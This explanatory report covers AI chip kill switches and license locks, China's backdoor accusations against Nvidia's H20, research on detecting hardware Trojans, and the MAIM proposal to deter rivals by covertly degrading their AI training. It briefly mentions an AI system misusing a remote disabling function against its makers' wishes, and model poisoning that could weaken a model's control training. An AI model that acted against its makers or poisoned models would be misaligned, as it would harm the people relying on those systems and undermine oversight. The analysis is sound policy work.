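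These designs are better suited to stopping smugglers than to restraining a great power. Petrie designed the locks mainly to withstand a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a harder case. Ansari thinks designers cannot make tampering impossible for states, so they should make chips that show evidence of it. That evidence would help only if inspectors could see the chips, and a rival would be unlikely to let them in during a crisis.

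American politicians have also proposed a shutdown power that doesn't require a lock in the chip. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Fines could reach $20 million a day. Such an order works on companies that must obey American courts, so it would do little against a foreign government's project.

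### Ninety-day licenses and instant commands

Suppose a country runs its AI projects on imported chips with 90-day licenses that expire evenly, so that one-ninetieth of them run out each day. If the issuer stops renewing them, the share of computing capacity left after t days is:

share left = 1 − t/90

A third of the capacity is gone after 30 days, two-thirds after 60 and all of it after 90. Over those 90 days, the country gets half its normal computing, or 45 days' worth.

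The country can choose which users lose chips first. If its most important AI project uses a third of the chips, the government can give that project the chips whose licenses expire last and keep it running at full capacity for 60 days. Businesses, universities and hospitals would bear the entire loss until then. A project that needed less than two more months of training could finish before it lost any chips. The owner may also be able to stretch a license that counts operations, as Petrie's does, by postponing less urgent work.

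Shorter licenses would leave less time for this. Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, and with a seven-day license a third of the capacity would be gone in just over two days. But a cut undersea cable or a fault at the issuer could then shut down a country's chips by accident, and its government might mistake the failure for an attack. Petrie therefore recommends backup channels such as satellite links.

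An instant command would give the target no time to rearrange its chips, but it would reach only those that were online. If it stopped 80 percent of the target's chips, it would immediately stop as many as the expiring 90-day licenses would in 72 days. The remaining 20 percent could run indefinitely, whereas the licenses would eventually stop those too.

The slower method leaves more room to bargain. If the two governments reached a deal after ten days, only 11 percent of the chips would have stopped, and the target country would have lost about half a day of computing. The issuer could restore the chips by sending new licenses. An instant command would do most of the damage before talks began, and the target could refuse to negotiate until its chips were restored.

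Neither method would erase a finished model, which the country could run on its own chips or on any foreign chips that still worked.

### Chip machines, harvesters and fighter jets

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites people familiar with the matter who say ASML can remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invades. According to TechCentral's reprint of the full story, ASML reassured Dutch officials that it had this ability, which comes from its regular servicing and updates. The machines also need so much upkeep that they would soon stop without ASML's spare parts. ASML and its customer TSMC declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time had already hinted that an invader would find the company's factories unusable,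 so in this case the owner would presumably want the machines switched off.

Someone remotely locked 27 farm vehicles, worth nearly $5 million, that Russian soldiers took from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol in 2022. DW, relaying a CNN report based on an unnamed source, reported that satellite positioning showed the vehicles arriving in Chechnya, 1,100 km away, where they would not start. The thieves could still sell them for parts, and some experts thought hackers might unlock them. That worry was reasonable because some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions.

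These cases involve equipment that an enemy has stolen or might capture, whereas a crisis shutdown would hit a buyer who had paid for the chips. European fears about the American F-35 fighter are therefore a closer comparison. In March 2025 Washington suddenly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. According to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, newspapers in several European countries then asked whether the United States could disable those countries' F-35s. The Pentagon replied that "there is no kill switch", as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, and Belgium's chief of defense said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

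Those denials did not address the more realistic danger, which is that the United States controls the constant upgrades the F-35 needs and could make a jet or even a whole fleet inoperable by delaying them (Fortune, 2025). In OPB (2025), the analyst Richard Aboulafia says the rumors probably reflect a lack of trust even if the switch is a myth. Allies may therefore worry about depending on American AI chips whether or not the chips contain a lock.

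A dispute over satellite terminals in October 2026 shows how an outside authority can limit equipment without switching it off. *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, a commentator's blog post (Marinero, 2026), relays Ukrainian reports that military Starshield terminals had stopped working above about 160 km/h, which disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX developed the system, said the US military and ultimately the president decided such limits. Other reports attributed the decision to Musk himself. Similar confusion during a chip shutdown would be dangerous because the target would not know whom to negotiate with.

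### A step short of force, or a weapon to use early

The best argument for a license system is that without one, a government might bomb a rival's data center. Sanctions and export bans mainly affect future purchases, so the rival can keep training on the chips it already has. A missile would stop the training but might kill people and start a war. Withholding licenses would reduce the rival's capacity without physical damage, and the issuer could restore that capacity within hours of a deal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such licenses a controllable pause button, which governments or international bodies could use even after the chips were in service.

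A shutdown would be reversible only in the sense that the chips would work again. The owner would not get back the lost weeks, and a patient harmed when a hospital's systems failed might not recover. The damage to trust would probably last longest. Once a government had shut down chips remotely, every foreign buyer would have reason to look for chips that government did not control. Schilling suggests in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* that even a ban on ASML's servicing could end up helping China.

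This makes a shutdown something like a weapon that works only once, and it loses value the longer it goes unused. If a rival replaced a quarter of its remaining foreign chips each year, 56 percent would be left after two years. Its engineers might also learn to break the locks. A government that expected to need a shutdown one day would therefore be tempted to use it early, as Israel did with the pagers.

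The rival would also feel pressure to act first. If it feared an instant shutdown command, it would disconnect its chips as soon as relations worsened, and the other side might read a mass disconnection as preparation for war. Licenses remove most of the benefit of disconnecting, since an offline chip still needs its license renewed. But if a country's computing capacity shrinks every day as licenses expire, it has reason to launch any attack that relies on its AI systems immediately, before it loses more capacity. It might also attack the other side's data centers to restore the balance.

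The threat of a shutdown could still discourage a dangerous project without being carried out, as the threat of sabotage is meant to do under the MAIM proposal. But the target would have to believe that its chips would keep running if it complied. If it expected to lose them anyway, it would have no reason to hold back.

A shutdown would be hard to carry out without harming civilians, because a license identifies a chip but not its current use, and a chip used to analyze medical scans one day can be used for a training run the next. The issuer could keep renewing hospitals' licenses, but their government could then seize those chips for its own project. Limiting how many chips can be linked together would harm civilians less, because a hospital usually needs only a few chips at a time to run a finished model. But it would still stop companies and universities from training large models for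 harmless purposes.

Outsiders might also get hold of the keys. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, could misuse a remote disabling function. According to Petrie, a thief who copied the signing keys could issue unlimited licenses and make the locks useless, while an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently, because nobody could renew their licenses. A terrorist group, or a third country hoping to set two powers against each other, might prefer to destroy the keys. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, giving different batches of chips different keys, and requiring several independent parties to approve each use.

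Sharing control among governments is difficult under a license system, because a government can stop the chips by refusing to renew the license. Ansari reports a proposal under which certain operations would need the approval of all or a majority of a group of governments. If five governments share control and three must approve each renewal, it takes three refusals to stop the chips. If all five must approve, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips, even though the rule is meant to prevent one country from abusing the switch.

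### Declared and secret switches

A declared shutdown switch and a secret one could use the same circuits but would have very different effects in a crisis. A buyer who knows about the switch can ask for a lower price, negotiate rules for its use or choose another supplier. If the chips stop, the buyer knows who did it and what would get them running again. The controller can also threaten to use a declared switch, but threatening to use a secret one would reveal it.

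The main advantage of a secret switch is that the target cannot prepare for it. But a target whose chips failed might blame the wrong country or assume that an attack had begun. If engineers found the switch before it was used, it would look like sabotage. A secret switch would also get no public testing, so a third party might find a flaw in it before the maker did.

The advocates of licensing propose only declared systems. CNAS says these systems need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, and recommends that the US government pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the locks to block legitimate work, copy data or alter calculations. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), which proposes a secure processor to enforce agreements between states, promises a fully open-source design that every party could audit.

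A finished chip may not match its design, even if that design is open, so Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips. If one chip in 100 contained a hidden change, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. At $40,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost about $12 million, plus the expense of examining them. A large buyer could afford that, but a hospital would have to rely on someone else's inspection.

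Audits also don't settle who should control the switch. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls remote disabling by the US government or American companies an enormous transfer of power to the United States. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote shutdown, ahead of any technical one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

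Supporters reply that the United States already has power over buyers' chips through export bans. A license system could let it sell to countries it would otherwise refuse. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) recommended exempting exported hardware from new restrictions if it contained an agreed set of security features. That is a good deal for a country that could not otherwise buy the chips, but much less attractive to a close ally that can already buy them without a lock.

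Some supporters would also restrict when governments could use the switch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Governments could write that limit into a treaty, but the chip could not enforce it, so a rival would have to trust the controller's judgment of what counted as extreme harm, probably when the two governments had little trust in each other.

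## China's backdoor inquiry into Nvidia's H20 chip

China's government treated the American plans to track and shut down AI chips as a reason to distrust chips that Chinese companies were already using. On 31 July 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for Chinese buyers. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors, and there is no public evidence of one. Chinese officials still discouraged purchases of the H20 and later barred foreign AI chips from new data centers built with state money.

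### The summons and Nvidia's denial

Nvidia launched the H20 in 2023 to comply with US export limits. Washington barred the chip in April 2025 and cleared it again in July, according to *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025). China's regulator summoned Nvidia over backdoor risks about two weeks after the chip was cleared, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

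Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, and that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

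The tracking proposals were real. The Chip Security Act was before Congress, and a week earlier the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. The claim about remote shutdown was weaker, because the regulator did not name the experts and remote shutdown locks for AI chips were still only a proposal. A plan to add a function to future chips is also poor evidence that existing ones have it. Lawmakers would have had less reason to demand tracking if Nvidia's chips could already report their location.

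China's Ministry of State Security had already warned on social media on 21 July that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and devices and control them with special signals. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

The summons itself carried no penalty, and Geopolitechs estimates that a fine under the laws the regulator cited would probably not exceed 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review like the one the regulator opened into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023. Micron failed that review seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its chips, and many companies not covered by the ban became wary of buying them.

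Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors through which anyone could remotely access or control them. It made a longer case in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it argued with American lawmakers as much as with Beijing. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It said phone-finding features were no precedent for kill switches because the phone's owner chooses whether to use them.

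In the post, Nvidia also discussed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993, with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. Nvidia cited the chip's flaws as proof that built-in access helps attackers. The best-known flaw, published by the researcher Matt Blaze in 1994, mainly hurt the government, because it let users keep the encryption while blocking official access. The Clipper Chip is better evidence for Nvidia's other point, that customers avoid products with a government backdoor.

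Nvidia should know what its own engineers designed, but it is less able to know whether an intelligence service tampered with a shipment after it left the factory, as Cisco discovered when the NSA's interceptions became public. A denial made in 2025 also could not rule out a backdoor in firmware updates the company might issue later.

Nvidia's position on tracking also shifted. In the post it defended software that runs with "the user's knowledge and consent", but in November 2026 it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to run its location software. Customers know about that software, so it is not a backdoor, but a company whose business depends on Nvidia chips has little choice about consenting.

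### From the H20 to the H200

By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged both state enterprises and private companies from using the chip for government or national security work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

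That autumn, China issued a broader rule that new data centers that had received any state money could use only Chinese AI chips, two people told Reuters (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Reuters via Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Owners of such centers that were less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed and cancel plans to buy more.

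Later in 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually in January 2026, and by May it had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

This time the main obstacle was Beijing. A US commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under Chinese import licenses. The United States had apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case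 import licenses*).

In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters, whose story AsiaOne reprinted as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed data center chips of this generation to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to the Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

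The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress said licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. At $30,000 per chip, that would pay for about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded other sales earlier or in another country, or it may still own much of the stockpile. The two sources may also have overestimated the stockpile's size.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but under the arrangement with Washington the chips enter the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff, before they go to China. This gives the American government a lawful opportunity to hold and open them. Months in a Hong Kong warehouse would give others a chance to open them too. There is no evidence that anybody tampered with these chips, but a buyer could not easily rule it out.

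### Fear of backdoors or help for Chinese chipmakers

Officials who feared backdoors and officials who wanted to help Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would have supported many of the same measures, so the most useful evidence about motive comes from details they would have disagreed on.

The August notices are consistent with a fear of backdoors. Officials who cared only about sales of Chinese chips would have had little reason to single out government and security work, since internet companies buy far more accelerators. The NSA's past interceptions, one of which involved a Chinese manufacturer's order, also gave China grounds for suspicion. The timing of the summons is weak evidence that the security concern was a pretext. Chinese companies had used the H20 for more than a year without public complaint from the regulator, but the tracking bill appeared in May 2025, while the chip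 was barred, and the chip's security became a practical question again only when sales were about to resume.

The later rules fit industrial policy better than concern about backdoors. A backdoor would be just as dangerous in a data center that was 60 percent complete as in one that was 20 percent complete. A 30 percent limit makes more sense if the government wanted to create demand for Chinese chips without wasting too much finished work.

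AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips. Officials worried about sabotage would probably have done the opposite, because one bad accelerator can disrupt an entire training run. The policy makes sense if they wanted Nvidia's chips only where Chinese ones were not good enough. It could also reflect a fear of spying, since finished models handle users' data, although training chips handle a company's most valuable secrets.

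The companies did not behave as if they feared Nvidia's hardware. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of its RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product, worth over $35 billion at list price. The orders do not show what Beijing believed, but the companies' willingness to buy is still informative because they have skilled security teams and a great deal to lose.

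Beijing also had reason to fear losing access to American chips, whether or not they contained a backdoor. Washington had barred H20 sales to China and allowed them again within about three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States aimed to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Geopolitechs reports that doubts about the H20 in China rose sharply after he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly called it outdated. AsiaOne attributes the later limits on the H200 to concern about dependence and mentions no technical finding against Nvidia.

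The accusation may also have been partly a bargaining tool. The summons came days after trade talks between China and the United States in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*), and because the regulator published no evidence, it could easily drop the accusation as part of a deal.

On balance, the restrictions were so broad mainly because China wanted to depend less on foreign chips and build up its own chipmakers. Officials responsible for government and military systems probably did fear backdoors, and that fear gave the policy a justification that was hard to refute. *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes the data center rule as part of an effort to promote Chinese chips, and argues that American restrictions encouraged the industry instead of holding China back.

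### Huawei, Supermicro and American fears

The United States has acted on similar suspicions about Chinese equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee called the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a security threat. Congress barred federal agencies from buying their equipment in 2018, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models for sale. Huawei has always denied helping the Chinese government spy. In 2020 American officials told The Wall Street Journal that the company could secretly enter phone networks through access points meant for the police, but they did not publish their evidence.

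Britain inspected Huawei's equipment before deciding to ban it. From 2010, a center in Oxfordshire, staffed by Huawei but overseen by British officials, examined the company's products and source code. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious flaws in Huawei's software engineering, which British security officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. The inspectors also could not fully confirm that British networks were running the code they had read. After nearly a decade of unusually good access, they had found no proof of a backdoor but could offer little reassurance that there was none.

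The best-known accusation of hardware tampering came in 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that subcontractors in China had added spy chips as small as a grain of rice to Supermicro's server boards, and that nearly 30 companies were affected. Apple and Amazon denied the report in unusual detail, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a retraction. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials.

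Bloomberg published a second investigation in 2021, again based largely on unnamed officials and security experts. Neither report came with an altered board that outsiders could examine, and none has surfaced since. This counts against the story, because if many boards had carried the chip, some would probably have reached second-hand dealers or independent researchers, and finding one would have made them famous. The chip may have been on only a few boards that investigators kept secret. Researchers have since shown that small implants on server boards are technically possible, but that is not evidence that an attack took place.

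Supermicro's shares still lost about two-fifths of their value on the day of the report. In 2019 Nikkei reported that the company was asking suppliers to move production out of China to reassure its American customers. Nvidia faced much the same problem as Supermicro, because neither company could prove with a test that its products were clean.

### What research on hardware Trojans has established

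Most academic work divides a hardware Trojan into a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the harm it does. Until the trigger occurs, the chip behaves normally, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the Trojan. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a laboratory testing a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. Real triggers can also depend on time or on a sequence of events, which makes exhaustive testing even less practical.

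Researchers have therefore looked for physical signs of Trojans. Extra circuits draw a little power and slightly change the timing of signals, so a laboratory can compare a suspect chip with one it knows to be clean. This works best when the Trojan is large relative to the chip, because even clean chips from the same wafer differ slightly, and those differences can hide a small change. The method also needs a clean chip, which does not exist if the designer put the Trojan in every copy.

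Most of these experiments use small circuits and Trojans that the researchers planted themselves, and real chips can be harder to interpret. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a hidden way into a programmable chip sold for military use. Its maker, Microsemi, said there was no deliberate backdoor and described the function as an internal test facility. Complex chips commonly contain such test functions, so investigators could find an undocumented feature in the H20 without being able to tell why it was there.

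### Forty changes under the microscope

The most direct check is to photograph a chip's circuits and compare them with the design files. Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, did this for four real chips made with older 90- to 28-nanometer processes. They could not alter the finished chips, so one team secretly made 40 small changes to the design files. Each change gave the other team the same kind of mismatch between file and chip that factory tampering would produce.

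The second team thinned the chips, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to compare the pictures with the files. It found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest features. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard blocks that make up a digital circuit.

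These results are encouraging for a defender. Each change had a 92.5 percent chance of discovery. If a Trojan required changes to three cells, and each was found or missed independently, all three would escape notice about once in 2,400 inspections. But the misses were not independent, since they all came from one chip, and a saboteur would try to choose the changes hardest to see.

An accelerator is much harder to inspect. The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, whose largest chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters of silicon, with features much smaller than those in the 28-nanometer chip. If a microscope recorded one point every 5 nanometers and 10 million points a second, it would need more than a month to image a single layer, and the chip has many layers. At the experiment's false alarm rate of about one in 3,000, a chip with three billion cells would produce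 a million false alarms. Several microscopes and better software could make the job manageable for a government, but each inspection covers only one chip and destroys it.

### A buyer without the design files

Nvidia or TSMC could in principle compare an H20 with its design files, but a Chinese buyer doesn't have those files. The buyer could photograph several H20s and compare them with each other, which might reveal tampering with one shipment. But a change that Nvidia made itself would appear in every chip, so this comparison would not reveal it. To find it, the buyer would have to reconstruct the design from photographs and work out what billions of transistors do.

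Even the design files would not settle a dispute with the designer, because a chip with a deliberate backdoor would match files that contained the same backdoor. Inspectors would also have to understand the design and judge whether an odd feature was meant for testing, repair or spying. Nvidia would be reluctant to give its most valuable secrets to a government that supports its competitors, and US export law might forbid it. A neutral laboratory could protect the secrets better, but both governments would have to trust it. Rivals would face a similar obstacle if they checked each other's training runs under a treaty by repeating part of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the shared computing infrastructure this would require "a tall order".

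The H20 runs only firmware signed with Nvidia's secret key, so an outsider would need that key to install altered code. But Nvidia could sign a harmful update that it wrote under government orders, and the chip would accept it. A valid signature therefore does not prove that the firmware is safe.

Signing keys can also leak. In 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look legitimate. The certificates were not for signing the chips' firmware, but the theft shows that a buyer depends on the maker's security as well as its honesty.

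A buyer can still limit the risk by comparing its firmware with copies that customers in other countries received, which would expose an update written only for China. It can also keep the chips off the internet and watch for unexplained traffic, which would make spying much harder but would not stop an implant triggered by a timer.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that a single device may be compromised, so for links between sites they require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, following an NSA principle called the Rule of Two. If each supplier had an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 0.25 percent. Comparing results from two kinds of accelerator follows the same principle, at roughly twice the cost, but it would not protect secrets that one of them had already leaked.

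Thiergart and colleagues also advise AI developers to work with chipmakers while a chip is being designed, because security features take years to develop. They note that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, and that chipmakers generally do not plan for physical attacks. Large American customers can press Nvidia to change this. A Chinese developer has much more influence over Huawei than over Nvidia, so buying domestically has a security advantage even if Nvidia has done nothing wrong.

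### What decoupling changes

If China stopped using American accelerators, American intelligence services would lose several ways into its AI projects. They could no longer intercept chips in transit, compel the designer to sign a harmful update, or use site visits by American field engineers. They would need insiders or a foothold in China's own supply chain, which they might have to build from nothing.

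Some foreign parts would remain. In October 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator. China may replace these too, but Iran's experience shows that domestically made equipment can still be a target. A saboteur would also need to penetrate fewer companies if a country relied on only one or two domestic designers.

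Decoupling would also remove one reason for restraint. An American saboteur who put a design flaw in an Nvidia chip would harm American companies too, a risk that wouldn't arise with a chip that only Chinese companies use. Fewer foreign researchers would test such a chip, so the flaw might take longer to find.

The United States mainly loses leverage, because it can threaten to withhold new chips, spare parts and updates only while China needs them. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese designers held 41 percent, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). US export bans caused much of that fall, so backdoor fears can account for only part of it. The US government also learns less about a rival's computing capacity when the rival buys its chips elsewhere.

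Some of that leverage remained in late 2026. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes Chinese companies hurrying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they feared that Washington would restrict remote use. They probably would not have done so if Chinese chips had met all their needs. But that fear also gives China a reason to spend more on ending its dependence on Nvidia.

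Chinese buyers are the first to pay for decoupling. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. For a cluster of 10,000 chips, which needs 1,250 servers, the increase would add about 5 billion yuan, or roughly $700 million. Growing demand and limits imposed by both governments helped raise the price. Companies that switch to Chinese chips avoid the increase, but they have to rewrite software and accept weaker training performance.

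Western countries have faced similar costs for removing Huawei equipment. US regulators estimated that small phone companies would need about $5 billion to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment, more than twice what Congress had first provided. When Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, ministers expected its restrictions on the company to cost up to £2 billion and delay the networks by two to three years.

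China's import limits may also have made tampering easier. AsiaOne reports that buyers who could not get enough approved chips turned to intermediaries and indirect routes, which carry the same risks as smuggled servers. Beijing could reduce those risks by letting in more licensed chips, but that would make Chinese companies more dependent on Nvidia.

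## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by degrading their training

A state with hidden access to a rival's AI hardware might use that access to slow the rival's training. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI projects and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

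"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain) could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it might destroy them all. Rivals would therefore disable such a project before it was finished, and if every government expected this, none would dare to start one. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other.

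### Between spying and open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks from mild to severe. Intelligence agencies begin by spying on a rival's projects to learn what to target. Covert sabotage comes next. If that fails, a state can turn to open cyberattacks, for example on cooling systems or power plants, then to physical strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues present physical strikes as a last resort.

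The paper discusses the covert step only briefly. It suggests that insiders could tamper with a model's weights, its training data or the factories that make AI chips, and that hackers could quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. It compares this to Stuxnet. Chip factories are the only hardware mentioned in the passage, which does not discuss intercepted servers or altered firmware and does not estimate how long the sabotage would delay a rival.

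In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These points support the case for missile strikes and blockades more than the case for secret tampering, because a data center's size makes it easy to bomb but does not help anyone alter the chips inside unnoticed. Their remark that most AI labs have lax security is more relevant to covert sabotage.

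### What a 20 percent loss buys

Suppose sabotage takes away a fraction f of the useful computation a cluster delivers, from the first day of a training run to the last. Then:

length of run = planned length / (1 − f)

A loss of 20 percent turns a six-month run into one of seven and a half months, a delay of about six weeks.

A country can also make up the loss by adding chips. If its computing capacity grows g-fold a year, the time it needs is:

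months of growth = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(g)

With 2.5-fold growth, about three months of growth make up a 20 percent loss. The table applies both formulas to other losses.

| Compute lost | Length of a six-month run | Growth needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.2 months | 0.4 months |
| 10% | 6.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 20% | 7.5 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 9.1 months |

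If the sabotage keeps affecting a fifth of all the country's chips, including new ones, the country stays about three months behind schedule. If new chips are unaffected, the delay shrinks to about a month after a year of 2.5-fold growth, because the original damage would then amount to only 8 percent of planned capacity.

A 20 percent loss would also be hard to hide. Meta's engineers could see training speed vary by 1 to 2 percent with the midday heat. A saboteur who slowed training by 3 percent, closer to that range, would delay a six-month run by less than six days. The developer can also borrow chips from other work. If the run uses 40 percent of the developer's chips and loses a fifth of their output, replacing the loss would take about 13 percent of the developer's other chips, assuming those work properly.

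How much a six-week delay matters depends on how far ahead the leading country is. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think tank's analysis of whether China would sabotage an American project, argues that the gap in capabilities matters, rather than who reaches a particular threshold first. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Delaying the American leader by six weeks would close about a quarter of a six-month gap, but would hardly matter if the lead were two years.

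### Spoiled models and early discovery

Sabotage that corrupts the model can cost more than sabotage that slows the run, because the developer loses work it has already done. Once engineers notice the problem, they return to the last clean checkpoint, so:

delay = time between the first corruption and its discovery + time spent removing the cause

If engineers notice the corruption after a month and need two weeks to remove the cause, the developer loses six weeks, the same as with a 20 percent slowdown. If the corruption begins after the first month of a six-month run and nobody notices until the run is over, the developer loses five months plus the time spent investigating.

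Developers would probably discover the tampering sooner than that. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that developers track a model's performance closely throughout training. MIRI is a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development. If developers had a 50% chance of noticing the corruption each month, and it began on the first day, they would lose two months on average, plus the time spent investigating. Random hardware faults like those Ma and colleagues studied would seldom cause such damage.

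A developer that never noticed the tampering would end up with a worse model. *AI Integrity* (2026) uses the term "model sabotage" for poisoning a model to make it, for example, less intelligent or less efficient. This could delay a rival by much more than one training run, because the developer might blame a sound new method and abandon it. But the saboteur would also have helped create a powerful AI system with unknown defects. The tampering might also have damaged the training that keeps the model under control, and loss of control is one of the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent.

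If engineers find a 20 percent slowdown after one month and fix it immediately, the run loses only about six days. If they instead stopped all work for three weeks to inspect every server, the inspection would delay the run more than the sabotage had.

### A threat that has to stay hidden

A rival must know about a threat to be deterred by it, but if a state proved its threat by naming the servers it had altered, the rival could replace them and the tampering would no longer work.

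One way around this is to announce the policy and hide the method. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach for deterring attacks on American AI projects. Officials would have a detailed, largely classified plan and publish a short, deliberately less specific statement. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague threats. They note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, and that no rival seems eager to find out how destructive an attack would have to be.

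That example works because everyone knows the United States has nuclear weapons. A threat to slow training through altered chips is much harder to believe without a demonstration. Even the agency making the threat might not know whether its implants would work on hardware the rival had since moved, updated or replaced.

Secret damage also gives a rival no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate their interventions to show growing discomfort, so that a rival can still back down, but a developer that blames a slow cluster on a bad batch of chips won't know it has a reason to. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. That may be true, but the victim still has to recognize the damage as sabotage, and covert degradation succeeds by preventing that.

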